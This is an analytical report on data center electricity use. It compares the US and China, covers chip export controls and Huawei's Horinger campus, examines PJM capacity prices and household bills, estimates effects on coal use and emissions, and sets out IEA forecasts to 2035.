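The estimates of the US share differ partly because the sources use different figures for China, and using the official 170 TWh in each narrows the gap. The Review's US share rises to 42%. The IEA's falls to 42% if its figure for China was 121 TWh and the other 49 TWh was missing from its world total. If the IEA counted those servers under other Asian countries, its world total would be right and the US share would stay at 46%. The Authority's share falls to 37%. The agreement at 42% is encouraging, although only the Review's figures include cryptocurrency mining.

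The US leads China even when the lowest estimate for the US industry as a whole, the IEA's 224 TWh, is compared with the highest estimate for China in 2025, the Review's 206 TWh. The lead is then only 9%.

Cryptocurrency mining is the strongest reason to doubt the US lead. The Review probably counts many American mines and few Chinese ones, so part of its 107 TWh gap between the countries comes from mining. If American mines used more than 107 TWh, China would be ahead in ordinary data centers by the Review's numbers, but the US Department of Energy estimates that they used 25 to 100 TWh in 2024. At the EIA's estimate of 70 TWh, the US leads by 243 TWh to 206 without mining, or about 1.2 to 1. Using the official Chinese figure instead of the Review's raises that ratio to 1.4 to 1.

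Combining the figures least favorable to the US lead from several sources also puts China ahead. If CAICT's 150 TWh for 2023 was right and consumption then grew as fast as the Review reports, China used 234 TWh in 2025, slightly more than the IEA's figure for the US. No organization has published such an estimate, and it contradicts the energy administration's 170 TWh. Still, the US lead in ordinary data centers is small enough that errors in the data could erase it.

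Every source therefore supports the claim that American data centers used more electricity in 2025 than those of any other country, but the ratio to China is uncertain. Compared with China's official figure of 170 TWh, US use is 1.3 times as high by the IEA's estimate, 1.5 times by the Authority's and 1.8 times by the Review's. The Authority's own figures for both countries give a ratio of 3.4, which is almost certainly too high. Narrowing the range further would require a published method for China's official figure and US data comparable to Ireland's meter readings.

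## Why so much of the demand is in the United States

### Location, ownership and use

The Review's table assigns electricity use to the country where the data center is located. If a person in Brazil asks a chatbot a question and servers in Virginia produce the answer, the electricity counts as American. An American company's data center in Dublin adds to Ireland's total, and the Japanese company NTT's sites in Northern Virginia add to the US total.

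Counting by owner would probably raise the US share, because American companies run so many large sites abroad. Counting all 7.7 TWh of Irish data center use as American, which is more than American companies use there, would raise the share only from 39.7% to 40.7%. Including every American-owned site abroad would raise it further, but we can't tell by how much from the companies' worldwide totals.

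Most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The chips and the building can also have different owners. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the data center company VNET, with Huawei chips that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, possibly owns and uses.

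Chinese companies also use a lot of computing capacity outside China. The foreign cloud capacity available to them this year equals about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips (1 million H100-equivalents), according to the South China Morning Post, as cited by Avdeev (2026) on the Russian trade site ServerNews. Epoch estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up roughly a third of China's domestic total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million. The electricity used by the rented chips appears in the statistics of the country that hosts them.

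### The cloud companies and their money

The large cloud companies are the main reason the US share is so high. The IEA's figures for hyperscale sites' 2025 electricity use and growth rate imply that these sites used roughly 167 TWh worldwide in 2024. The American ones used about 110 TWh, or two-thirds of that. All other American data centers used 73 TWh, or 29% of the 249 TWh used by non-hyperscale data centers worldwide.

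That 29% is slightly above the American share of the world economy, which is about a quarter. If the US had also had 29% of hyperscale use, its data centers would have used about 122 TWh in 2024 instead of 183. The calculation is approximate because it mixes two IEA editions, but the difference between two-thirds and 29% is too large for that to explain.

The companies behind these sites are mostly American. Five technology companies had capital expenditure of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which expected a further 75% rise in 2026. The five now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that America's biggest technology companies would spend about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, on computing clusters in 2026, and that all companies and governments worldwide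 would spend almost $1 trillion on data centers.

These amounts measure ownership, and some of the money pays for buildings abroad. But a company has good reasons to build in its home country first. It already has staff, power contracts and half-finished campuses there, and an American company needs no export license to install American chips in the United States. The big Chinese cloud companies Alibaba and Tencent have likewise built mostly in China. Chinese firms also have less AI revenue to spend on building. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

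### Northern Virginia, land and tax breaks

Northern Virginia was a center of the internet before cloud computing existed. In 1992, network operators set up MAE-East there, one of the first places where separate networks exchanged traffic. Data centers gathered nearby because short cables made connections faster and cheaper, and each new one brought more fiber and specialized builders. The effect has lasted, and Virginia alone has more than a third of the hyperscale sites in the Harvard-led study, while nearly half of all American data centers are in five regions, according to e-mc2.gr's *AI Surge Could Mean Grid Strain or Gain, Depending on Policy*.

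Early internet hubs explain where data centers are within the US much better than why the US has so many. London, Amsterdam and Frankfurt also had early internet exchanges, yet Europe as a whole uses less than half as much data center electricity as the US.

Distance also matters less for AI. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a signal from London to Virginia and back takes about 60 milliseconds. That is too slow for some financial trading, but hardly noticeable to someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to finish a paragraph. American data centers can therefore serve many foreign AI users, unless local law requires those users' data to stay in their own country.

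Most states offer tax breaks to data centers, usually a sales tax exemption on equipment. The exemption can be worth more than cheap electricity. Epoch estimates that the VNET site cost $8.4 billion and has 221 megawatts of computing equipment. At an American site with the same costs, a 6% sales tax would come to about $500 million if it applied to the full cost. Electricity would cost about $186 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming a PUE of 1.2 and constant full load. An operator who replaces the servers every five years or so gets most of the tax saving again each time.

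There is some evidence that the exemptions attract investment to individual states. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies receiving the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. But a company that turned down Virginia would probably have gone to another state, such as Ohio or Texas, so competition between states mostly moves data centers within the US. The exemptions' effect on total US investment must be smaller than the state estimates, and it could be close to zero.

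The US also has plenty of flat, cheap land near power lines. This gives it a clear advantage over places like Singapore, where the government paused approvals for new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but not over China.

### Electricity prices

Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU pay two to three times as much for electricity as US companies. For an ordinary data center with inexpensive servers, that difference is a strong reason to build outside the EU.

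Cheap electricity is a weaker reason for an AI site, because the chips cost much more than the power. Spread over five years, the $8.4 billion in the example above is about $1.7 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price would add $186 million a year, or 11%. Most AI developers would pay that much to open a site a year earlier, so the speed of a grid connection probably matters more to them than the price per kilowatt-hour.

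Electricity prices explain the American lead over China even less well. If cheap and plentiful electricity decided where data centers went, China would be first. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China as the leader in energy, and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

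### The US share of AI computing

The US has a much larger share of AI computing capacity than of data center electricity. According to Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the US and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share of data center electricity is 40% in the Review and 46% in the IEA's estimates.

Epoch works mainly from customs records. Companies in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Taiwan's exports show where most of them go, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the data. In the first half of 2026, the US share of new capacity was even higher, at 78%.

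Customs records can miss chips that pass through a third country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. But even if China had twice the capacity Epoch estimates, and the other countries' figures were right, the US share would still be about 65%.

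The shares were similar in an older count. In May 2025, the US had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI clusters in Epoch AI's database, and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same data and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only systems that Epoch could verify.

The US share of AI capacity is higher than its share of data center electricity use mainly because most of that electricity still goes to ordinary computing. A bank's payment system in Frankfurt or a video service in Shanghai adds to its country's electricity use without adding AI capacity. Suppose the US used 72% of the IEA's 155 TWh for AI-focused sites, or 112 TWh. The other 112 TWh of the IEA's US total would then be 34% of the world's non-AI use. Together, the two amounts are 46% of all data center electricity use.

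The 112 TWh figure is probably too high, since Our World in Data's estimate for American AI-focused sites implies 63 to 105 TWh. Some overestimate is likely because countries with older or weaker chips use more electricity for the same amount of computing. The best AI chips' performance per watt has improved by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA (2026). At that rate, a five-year-old chip needs roughly four to five times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. Older buildings, which have higher PUEs, add to the difference.

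何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing capacity. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing capacity of the average chip elsewhere.

Data center demand is concentrated in the United States partly because the leading American developers do most of their AI training at home. Training a large model ties thousands of chips together in one job, so developers want them on one site or on a few sites close together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper from April 2025, projected that the largest of these systems could need 9 GW of power by 2030 if growth continued, which is more than the average draw of all the data centers in Germany. But training alone can't explain the American share of AI electricity. The IEA finds that running finished models now uses more energy than training them. Developers could do that work closer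 to their users, yet most of the new chips still go to the US.

### China's power and its missing chips

China has the electricity for data centers but lacks the chips. Huawei, the country's biggest AI chip developer, has built a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where local authorities demolished villages to make room for data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the campus's computing capacity.

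Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units show roughly how much power the servers inside can draw. One of the three zones had too few cooling units for AI servers, so Cottier and Bye left it out. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and a plume of condensed vapor over one cooling tower suggested that the site was running, although one of the four buildings had not yet started up.

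The 286 megawatts is the buildings' capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts for the three working buildings, because it assumes that operators have filled only about 76% of the racks. The fourth building should bring the total to 216 megawatts in December 2026.

Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate that the three buildings contain about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Each 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as an H100. The campus therefore has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site, which is the largest AI data center in the world. The estimate could be as low as 36,000 or as high as 141,000, which would be about 12% of Colossus 2.

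The Chinese site at Horinger draws 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so Horinger needs about three times as much electricity for the same computing. That ratio is likely to increase, because Epoch expects Horinger's power to double by early 2028 while its computing capacity grows by 74%.

Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI sites, but its computing equipment would use 1.5 TWh a year at constant full load. That is less than 1% of the 170 TWh that Chinese officials report for the country's computing centers. China is the second-largest user of data center electricity mostly because of ordinary computing rather than AI.

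*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power supply could help it close the gap in AI. Electricity can make up for inefficient chips, up to a point, because a company can install three weak chips in place of one strong one if it can get them. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in a data center in Inner Mongolia, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

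### What US export controls do

Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The chip restrictions keep Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centers, apart from smuggled ones. The equipment restrictions limit what Huawei can make instead, and the most advanced factories it can use are several years behind those that make Nvidia's chips.

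The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI chip's processor. China makes very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much computing capacity as Nvidia, down from just under 4% in 2026.

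The controls lower Chinese electricity use by reducing the number of AI chips China has, but they also leave it with less efficient chips, which need more electricity for each calculation. The first effect is almost certainly larger, since Chinese developers would buy far more chips if they could. Many would choose Western ones, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

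Relaxing the export controls could noticeably change the comparison with the US. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank that wants to keep the controls, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million chips would use up to 34 TWh a year, not counting cooling, at about 1.3 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server.

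Chip production now limits the construction of AI data centers, according to CNAS (2026), another American think tank, so a chip sold to China is often one that another buyer can't have. In the extreme case where all three million chips would otherwise have run in the US, selling them to China would shrink the Review's 107 TWh gap between the two countries by up to 68 TWh. Much of the American lead could therefore depend on where the US government allows chips to be sold.

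### Whether demand is moving abroad

The biggest obstacle to building in the US is the wait for a grid connection. In Texas, requests to connect large users, about three-quarters of them data centers, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The state's highest recorded demand is 85 GW. Developers will build only part of this, but they kept adding requests even when the queue was already very long, which suggests that the wait was not about to drive them out of the country.

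Many developers have instead planned to generate their own electricity from gas to avoid the queue for a grid connection. This is expensive, because a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, according to the IEA. Using satellite tracking, the IEA also found that only about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. Still, developers willing to pay for that much spare equipment must have strong reasons to stay in the United States.

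Local opposition is also growing, mainly over electricity prices and the environment. It can stop a project, but a company rejected by one county can apply in another, so canceled projects are poor evidence that demand has moved abroad.

The Gulf has the most ambitious data center plans outside the US and China. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, on a campus planned for 5 GW. At a load factor of 60%, the whole campus would use about 26 TWh a year, less than half of the increase in American data centers' electricity use in 2025. War has since made the region riskier. Epoch warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Attackers have also targeted data centers in conflict zones, and the IEA thinks the conflict in the Middle East could affect where companies build.

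Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes Southeast Asia as another emerging location for data centers. Some of that growth moved from Singapore, not the US, when Singapore stopped approving new sites and developers went across the border to Johor in Malaysia.

Data center electricity use rose by 25.5% in the US in 2025 and by 10% in Europe, according to the Review. The IEA also estimates faster growth in the US, at 22% compared with 12% in the rest of the world. Together with the 78% of new AI capacity that went to the US in early 2026, this is fairly strong evidence that demand had not moved abroad on a large scale by then. Some projects may still have gone elsewhere, since nobody knows how fast American use would have grown with quicker grid connections. Some of the imported chips may also be stored in warehouses until power is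 available.

The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because of limits on grid capacity and permits. If those limits start to push AI sites abroad, the shift should appear in chip import data before it appears in electricity statistics, because Cottier and Bye assume about four months between a chip's sale and its first use, and the Review publishes its figures only once a year.

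## Effects on American electricity supply, bills and emissions

Data centers used about 5% of American electricity in 2025 according to the IEA and about 7% according to the Review. But the IEA attributes around half of that year's increase in US electricity demand to them. Worldwide, they accounted for about 14% of the increase, according to the Energy Institute.

A small group of users can account for much of the growth when everyone else's use is nearly flat:

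share of growth = share of total use × the group's growth rate ÷ total growth rate

By the IEA's figures, data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, and their use grew by 22% in 2025, which added 1% to national demand. Total demand grew by about 2%, so data centers accounted for about half of the growth. The Review reports faster growth in both data center use and national demand, and data centers also account for nearly half of the national growth in its figures. In China, where consumption rose by roughly 490 TWh, the same 41 TWh increase would have been 8% of the growth.

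By the IEA's count, data centers added 69 TWh of electricity use, or 9% of the worldwide increase of about 800 TWh. Bove (2026), in the Fortune article *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year*, gives this share as 17%, which is the rate at which data centers' own use grew.

### Virginia, Oregon and Texas

Data centers use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) study *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). In the Harvard-led study, Oregon's hyperscale sites used about half as much electricity as Virginia's. Oregon also has about half as many people, so its hyperscale demand per resident is about the same.

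Companies have announced 371 data center projects in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW by 2030, according to Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*. That equals 46% of the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid.

### How a new data center reaches a household bill

A household can end up paying more because of a data center it has no connection with. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, describe the main steps:

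1. **Lines and substations.** The utility connects the site and strengthens the grid around it. It can charge the data center for equipment that serves only that site, but customers across the region usually share the cost of larger upgrades.
2. **Electricity.** In a wholesale market, the grid operator accepts the cheapest power plants first and keeps going until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them, so extra demand can raise the price of every kilowatt-hour.
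3. **Capacity.** Some regions also pay plants to be available at times of peak demand, whether or not they end up running. Higher forecasts of peak demand raise these payments.
4. **Division of costs.** The utility adds up its costs, and state regulators decide how much households, businesses and industry each pay. They base the split partly on how much electricity each group uses and partly on its demand at peak times.

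In states without a competitive market for generation, the utility builds its own plants. Regulators let it charge customers for the cost plus a profit, so customers bear much of the risk that a new plant turns out to be unnecessary.

New demand can also lower bills, because much of a power system's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so its fixed costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2 TWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year to the fixed costs, the average falls to 9.2 cents. If it adds $300 million, the average rises to 10.8 cents, and the break-even amount is $200 million. Much of the dispute over bills is about whether real data centers add more or less than the break-even amount.

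### Capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest

The strongest evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. PJM holds auctions to secure capacity for a future year starting June 1. Every plant accepted in an auction gets the same price. At $325 per megawatt-day, a plant with 1,000 megawatts of dependable capacity earns about $119 million a year on top of its electricity sales.

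The prices and totals below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets.

| Year of supply | Price per megawatt-day | Total | Data center demand in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not given |
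| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21.5 GW |

The price rose ninefold in a single auction. It would probably have risen further since then without the price cap that PJM agreed with the region's governors and federal regulators.

Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of the costs in the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centers. Beer and colleagues, consultants paid by the industry's Data Center Coalition, found that demand growth, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the ninefold increase. They attribute the other half to power plant retirements and changes in market rules, such as lower ratings for the dependability of fossil-fuel plants. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but they are close even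 though one comes from a critic of the industry and the other from a consultancy working for it.

PJM's planning figures imply a forecast peak of about 166 GW for 2028/29, with data centers making up 13% of it, but Monitoring Analytics attributes 38% of the cost of that year's capacity auction to them. Their share of the cost is larger than their share of demand because their demand raises the price PJM pays for everyone's capacity.

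In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers was for data centers that had not yet been built, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. PJM has to secure capacity before demand arrives, so some payment in advance is unavoidable. But if the demand forecast is too high, customers pay for capacity that nobody needs.

### Too little new supply

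Few new power plants have appeared, although high prices should attract them. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 megawatts of new plants and upgrades to existing ones. In the previous auction, the peak demand forecast rose by about 5,250 megawatts, nearly 5,100 of them from data centers, according to PJM (2025).

The July auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of the capacity it needs to meet its reliability standard, under which supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. PJM expects reserves of 14.7% above peak demand in 2028/29, against a target of 20%. That leaves less spare capacity to cover a heat wave or a plant failure, though blackouts are not certain.

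The price cap saves customers money now, but PJM acknowledges that it can also reduce investment in new supply. PJM held the last two auctions only about two years ahead instead of the usual three or more, which left developers little time to build new plants. A higher price might therefore have cost customers more without adding many plants by 2028.

### What this adds to a bill

Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up 50% from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics estimates that $11.11 of the 2026 figure came from data centers' effect on capacity prices. That is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $10 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month, if the utility passes it on in full and households pay the average amount. Utility Dive (2026) reports $10.48 per megawatt-hour when July is included.

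The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect on electricity prices or transmission costs, so the full effect is probably larger. But data centers did not cause most of the 50% increase. Electricity prices accounted for about 61% of the increase and capacity for about 34%, and electricity was expensive mainly in winter. It cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January and $82 in February, then $40 to $48 from March to June, below the $49 average for the first half of 2025. Data centers run all year, so they can't be the main cause of a two-month price spike, although they do leave less spare supply for cold days.

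The auction totals overstate what customers pay. NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* puts the July auction's cost to consumers at $16.4 billion. PJM (2026) explains that the real cost is lower because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price.

### The evidence that data centers lowered rates

By contrast, Watten and colleagues estimate that data center growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered average US residential rates by about 6%. They estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4%.

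A simple comparison between states can't show whether data centers lower electricity prices, because companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues needed something that affects where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity prices. They used the length of the interstate highways that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Companies later laid fiber-optic cables along these highways, and data centers need fast connections. The researchers also adjusted for each state's population and economic output.

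One weakness of the method is that highways predict the location of data centers only moderately well, although a statistical test designed for such cases still rules out an increase in rates. A bigger concern is that highways also attract factories and warehouses. If those facilities lowered rates by spreading fixed costs, and the adjustment for economic output didn't fully account for them, the study would overstate how much data centers lowered rates.

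Other evidence supports this. Virginia's rates rose at close to the national average despite its many data centers. California's average prices rose by nearly 40% with little data center growth, largely because of wildfire costs. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. Their own firm, E3, did some of this research, including a study that found Amazon sites paid on average $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. They also cite a Georgia Tech paper that found a small increase in rates after a county's first data center arrived, and a Berkeley Lab study in which PJM was an exception to the general pattern.

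The EPRI result and the PJM figures are compatible because they cover different periods. The EPRI data end in 2024, and customers did not start paying the much higher capacity prices until June 2025. Before then, PJM had plenty of spare capacity and data centers helped pay for it. Watten and colleagues warn that the effect could reverse if shortages of turbines and transformers, or slow permitting, make new supply more expensive than existing supply. The PJM auctions suggest that this has already happened there.

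### Whether market rules are to blame

In *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, Omaar and Pasricha (2026) argue that market rules decide whether household bills rise. Where utilities pay for capacity in advance, a forecast of rising demand can raise bills before anyone builds a data center. Similar growth doesn't cause the same jump in prices in markets that pay plants only for the electricity they deliver.

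Texas is a useful comparison with PJM because its main market pays generators for electricity but has no capacity auction. Zhou and colleagues modeled the effect of building all 38.9 GW of data center projects announced there. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 1.1 cents in PJM. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase and transmission charges the other 32%.

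The lack of a capacity auction doesn't protect households if demand grows much faster than supply, though it does seem to delay the cost until the data centers are running. The 1.64-cent increase is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because many announced projects never open. In the model, building gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents. Leaving data centers out when dividing up transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents, because other customers then had to pay the data centers' share.

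### Rules to make data centers pay

Utilities and regulators have responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which set special contract terms for very large customers. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 or 2026. Typical terms are a minimum monthly payment, a contract of more than ten years, a fee for leaving early and a contribution to construction costs. Georgia has strengthened its contract and minimum-payment rules, and Missouri introduced a tariff before it had many data centers. In March 2026, seven large technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

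These tariffs work well against the risk that a utility builds a substation and a power plant for a data center that never opens, because a minimum payment keeps other customers from having to cover the cost. But even if a data center pays its own bill in full, a tariff doesn't stop its demand from raising the wholesale price that everyone pays. That price effect was about two-thirds of the problem in the Texas model.

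Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to take data centers out of the main capacity auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one. Data centers would then pay for their own capacity, and their demand would no longer raise the price for households. Prices in the separate auction would probably be very high until developers build more power plants.

PJM has chosen a more limited plan, a one-time purchase of extra capacity to cover the shortfall. According to PJM (2026), it would sign contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, 71% above the latest auction price. Buying the full 6,831 megawatts would cost up to $1.4 billion a year. PJM would divide the cost among utilities and other electricity suppliers according to the growth in large loads in each area.

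PJM can't charge data centers directly under its backstop auction plan. It bills electricity suppliers, and states regulate how those suppliers pass on the cost. The plan's success therefore depends on states protecting their other customers, as PJM has said (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale markets, approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, according to *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026). PJM filed a new version on October 29 and hopes to open bidding on March 1, 2027.

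By then the purchase may be much smaller. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 megawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. This supports the complaint that customers pay for demand that may never arrive. The July auction had already fixed the 2028/29 capacity price using the higher forecasts.

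### Coal, gas prices and cold weather

According to the Energy Institute, US coal generation rose by 13% in 2025 and the country's energy-related emissions rose by 3.2%, the largest increase of any major economy. In tonnes, the emissions increase was four times China's. Data centers' electricity use also grew quickly that year, but that alone doesn't show that they caused these increases.

The IEA gives two other main reasons. Natural gas was expensive, so power companies ran their coal plants more and their gas plants less. A cold winter also increased gas use for heating, which has little to do with data centers. Across all advanced economies, emissions rose by 0.5%, and the IEA estimates that they would have continued to fall if not for the weather.

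By a rough calculation, data centers could have caused at most half to three-quarters of the increase in coal generation. American coal plants generated roughly 650 TWh in 2024, so a 13% rise is about 85 TWh. Data centers' electricity use grew by 41 TWh in 2025 according to the IEA, or 64 TWh according to the Review. The upper limit assumes that coal supplied all of this growth, but gas and other plants supplied part of it, so the true share must be lower.

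The US emits roughly 5 billion tonnes of energy-related carbon dioxide a year, so a 3.2% rise is about 150 million tonnes. At about 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the rate for the fuel mix in the Harvard-led study, the extra data center demand added 12 to 19 million tonnes, or 8% to 13% of the national increase. If coal had supplied all the extra demand, at about 1 kilogram per kilowatt-hour, the share would be 27% to 43%.

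The right figure is probably between these ranges. The average mix includes nuclear plants and wind farms, which would have run just as much without the data centers. When demand rises, the extra power comes mostly from gas and coal plants. But solar generation grew by 28% in 2025, and that increase was larger than the growth in data centers' electricity use. Developers built some of that solar because technology companies had agreed to buy the power, so it would be unfair to count the data centers' demand but not these plants. Technology companies signed around 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

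Data centers could also have increased coal use indirectly, by raising demand for gas and therefore its price. Watten and colleagues think this effect is likely to be small, though their study didn't measure it. So expensive gas and cold weather are better explanations for the jump in 2025 than data centers. But gas prices and winter weather vary from year to year, while a new data center adds to demand for as long as it operates.

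### Gas plants at the data center

Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines or engines on their own land. Pipelines deliver the gas, and the generators power the data center directly.

Electricity demand at AI data centers can rise or fall sharply within a short time as thousands of chips start or stop work together, and gas generators can have trouble adjusting quickly enough. The IEA considers on-site batteries a critical technology because they can absorb these sudden changes while the generators run at a steadier level.

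Most of the planned on-site gas generation is in the United States. By the IEA's count, developers had started work on only about a fifth of the projects, so very little of the planned generation can be operating yet. On-site gas therefore can't have had much effect on national emissions in 2025, and adding the full announced capacity to current gas use would seriously overestimate the total.

If developers build these plants, the effect on other customers' bills is uncertain. A data center with its own supply doesn't raise the capacity price or require new transmission lines. But it pays nothing toward the fixed costs of the grid, so other customers lose the benefit that Watten and colleagues describe. It also still competes with power companies for gas and turbines. Emissions per kilowatt-hour are likely to be higher than at a large modern gas plant, because small turbines and engines usually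 waste more of the fuel's energy.

### Local opposition and state limits

About 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a Gallup poll that Watten and colleagues cite. Besides higher bills, opponents worry about noise, air pollution and water use. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 16 projects worth a combined $64 billion in 2025, according to Bove.

Many cities and towns have temporarily stopped approving data centers, and lawmakers in several states have proposed bans. Maine's legislature went furthest, approving a statewide moratorium in April 2026 and leaving the final decision to Governor Janet Mills.

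A local ban on data centers can keep out noise and turbines, but it does much less to hold down electricity bills. PJM sets capacity prices for a region of 13 states, so a Pennsylvania town that rejects a data center may pay the same higher price if the company builds in Ohio instead. A state outside such a market, where one utility builds the power plants and the lines, has more control over what its customers pay.

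## Forecasts and what they imply for the US share

Forecasts of global data center electricity use in 2035 differ by a factor of two, but forecasts of the US share differ much less. The IEA's US and world figures imply a US share of 45% in 2030, and those from the research firm BloombergNEF imply roughly 43% to 49% in 2035. Each is fairly close to the same organization's US share for 2025.

### The main forecasts

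The IEA's central forecast, the Base Case, has data centers using 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA starts from the industry's own projections of server shipments, in which annual shipments of AI chips grow 2.2-fold over those five years. It has kept this forecast almost unchanged since April 2025 despite the investment boom, because it thinks shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections will hold construction back. Three other cases use different assumptions:

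| IEA case | Main assumption | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, and shortages ease | 1,008 | 1,637 |
| Base | Shipments grow as the industry projects | 945 | 1,193 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, met with less electricity | 868 | 1,013 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, less investment, local delays | 833 | 942 |

The highest case is 21% above the lowest in 2030 and 74% above it in 2035, though the IEA calls its 2035 figures exploratory. In the agency's 2025 edition, consumption in the Headwinds Case, its pessimistic scenario, leveled off at around 700 TWh. In the 2026 tables it reaches 942 TWh, which means data centers would nearly double their electricity use in ten years even in that case.

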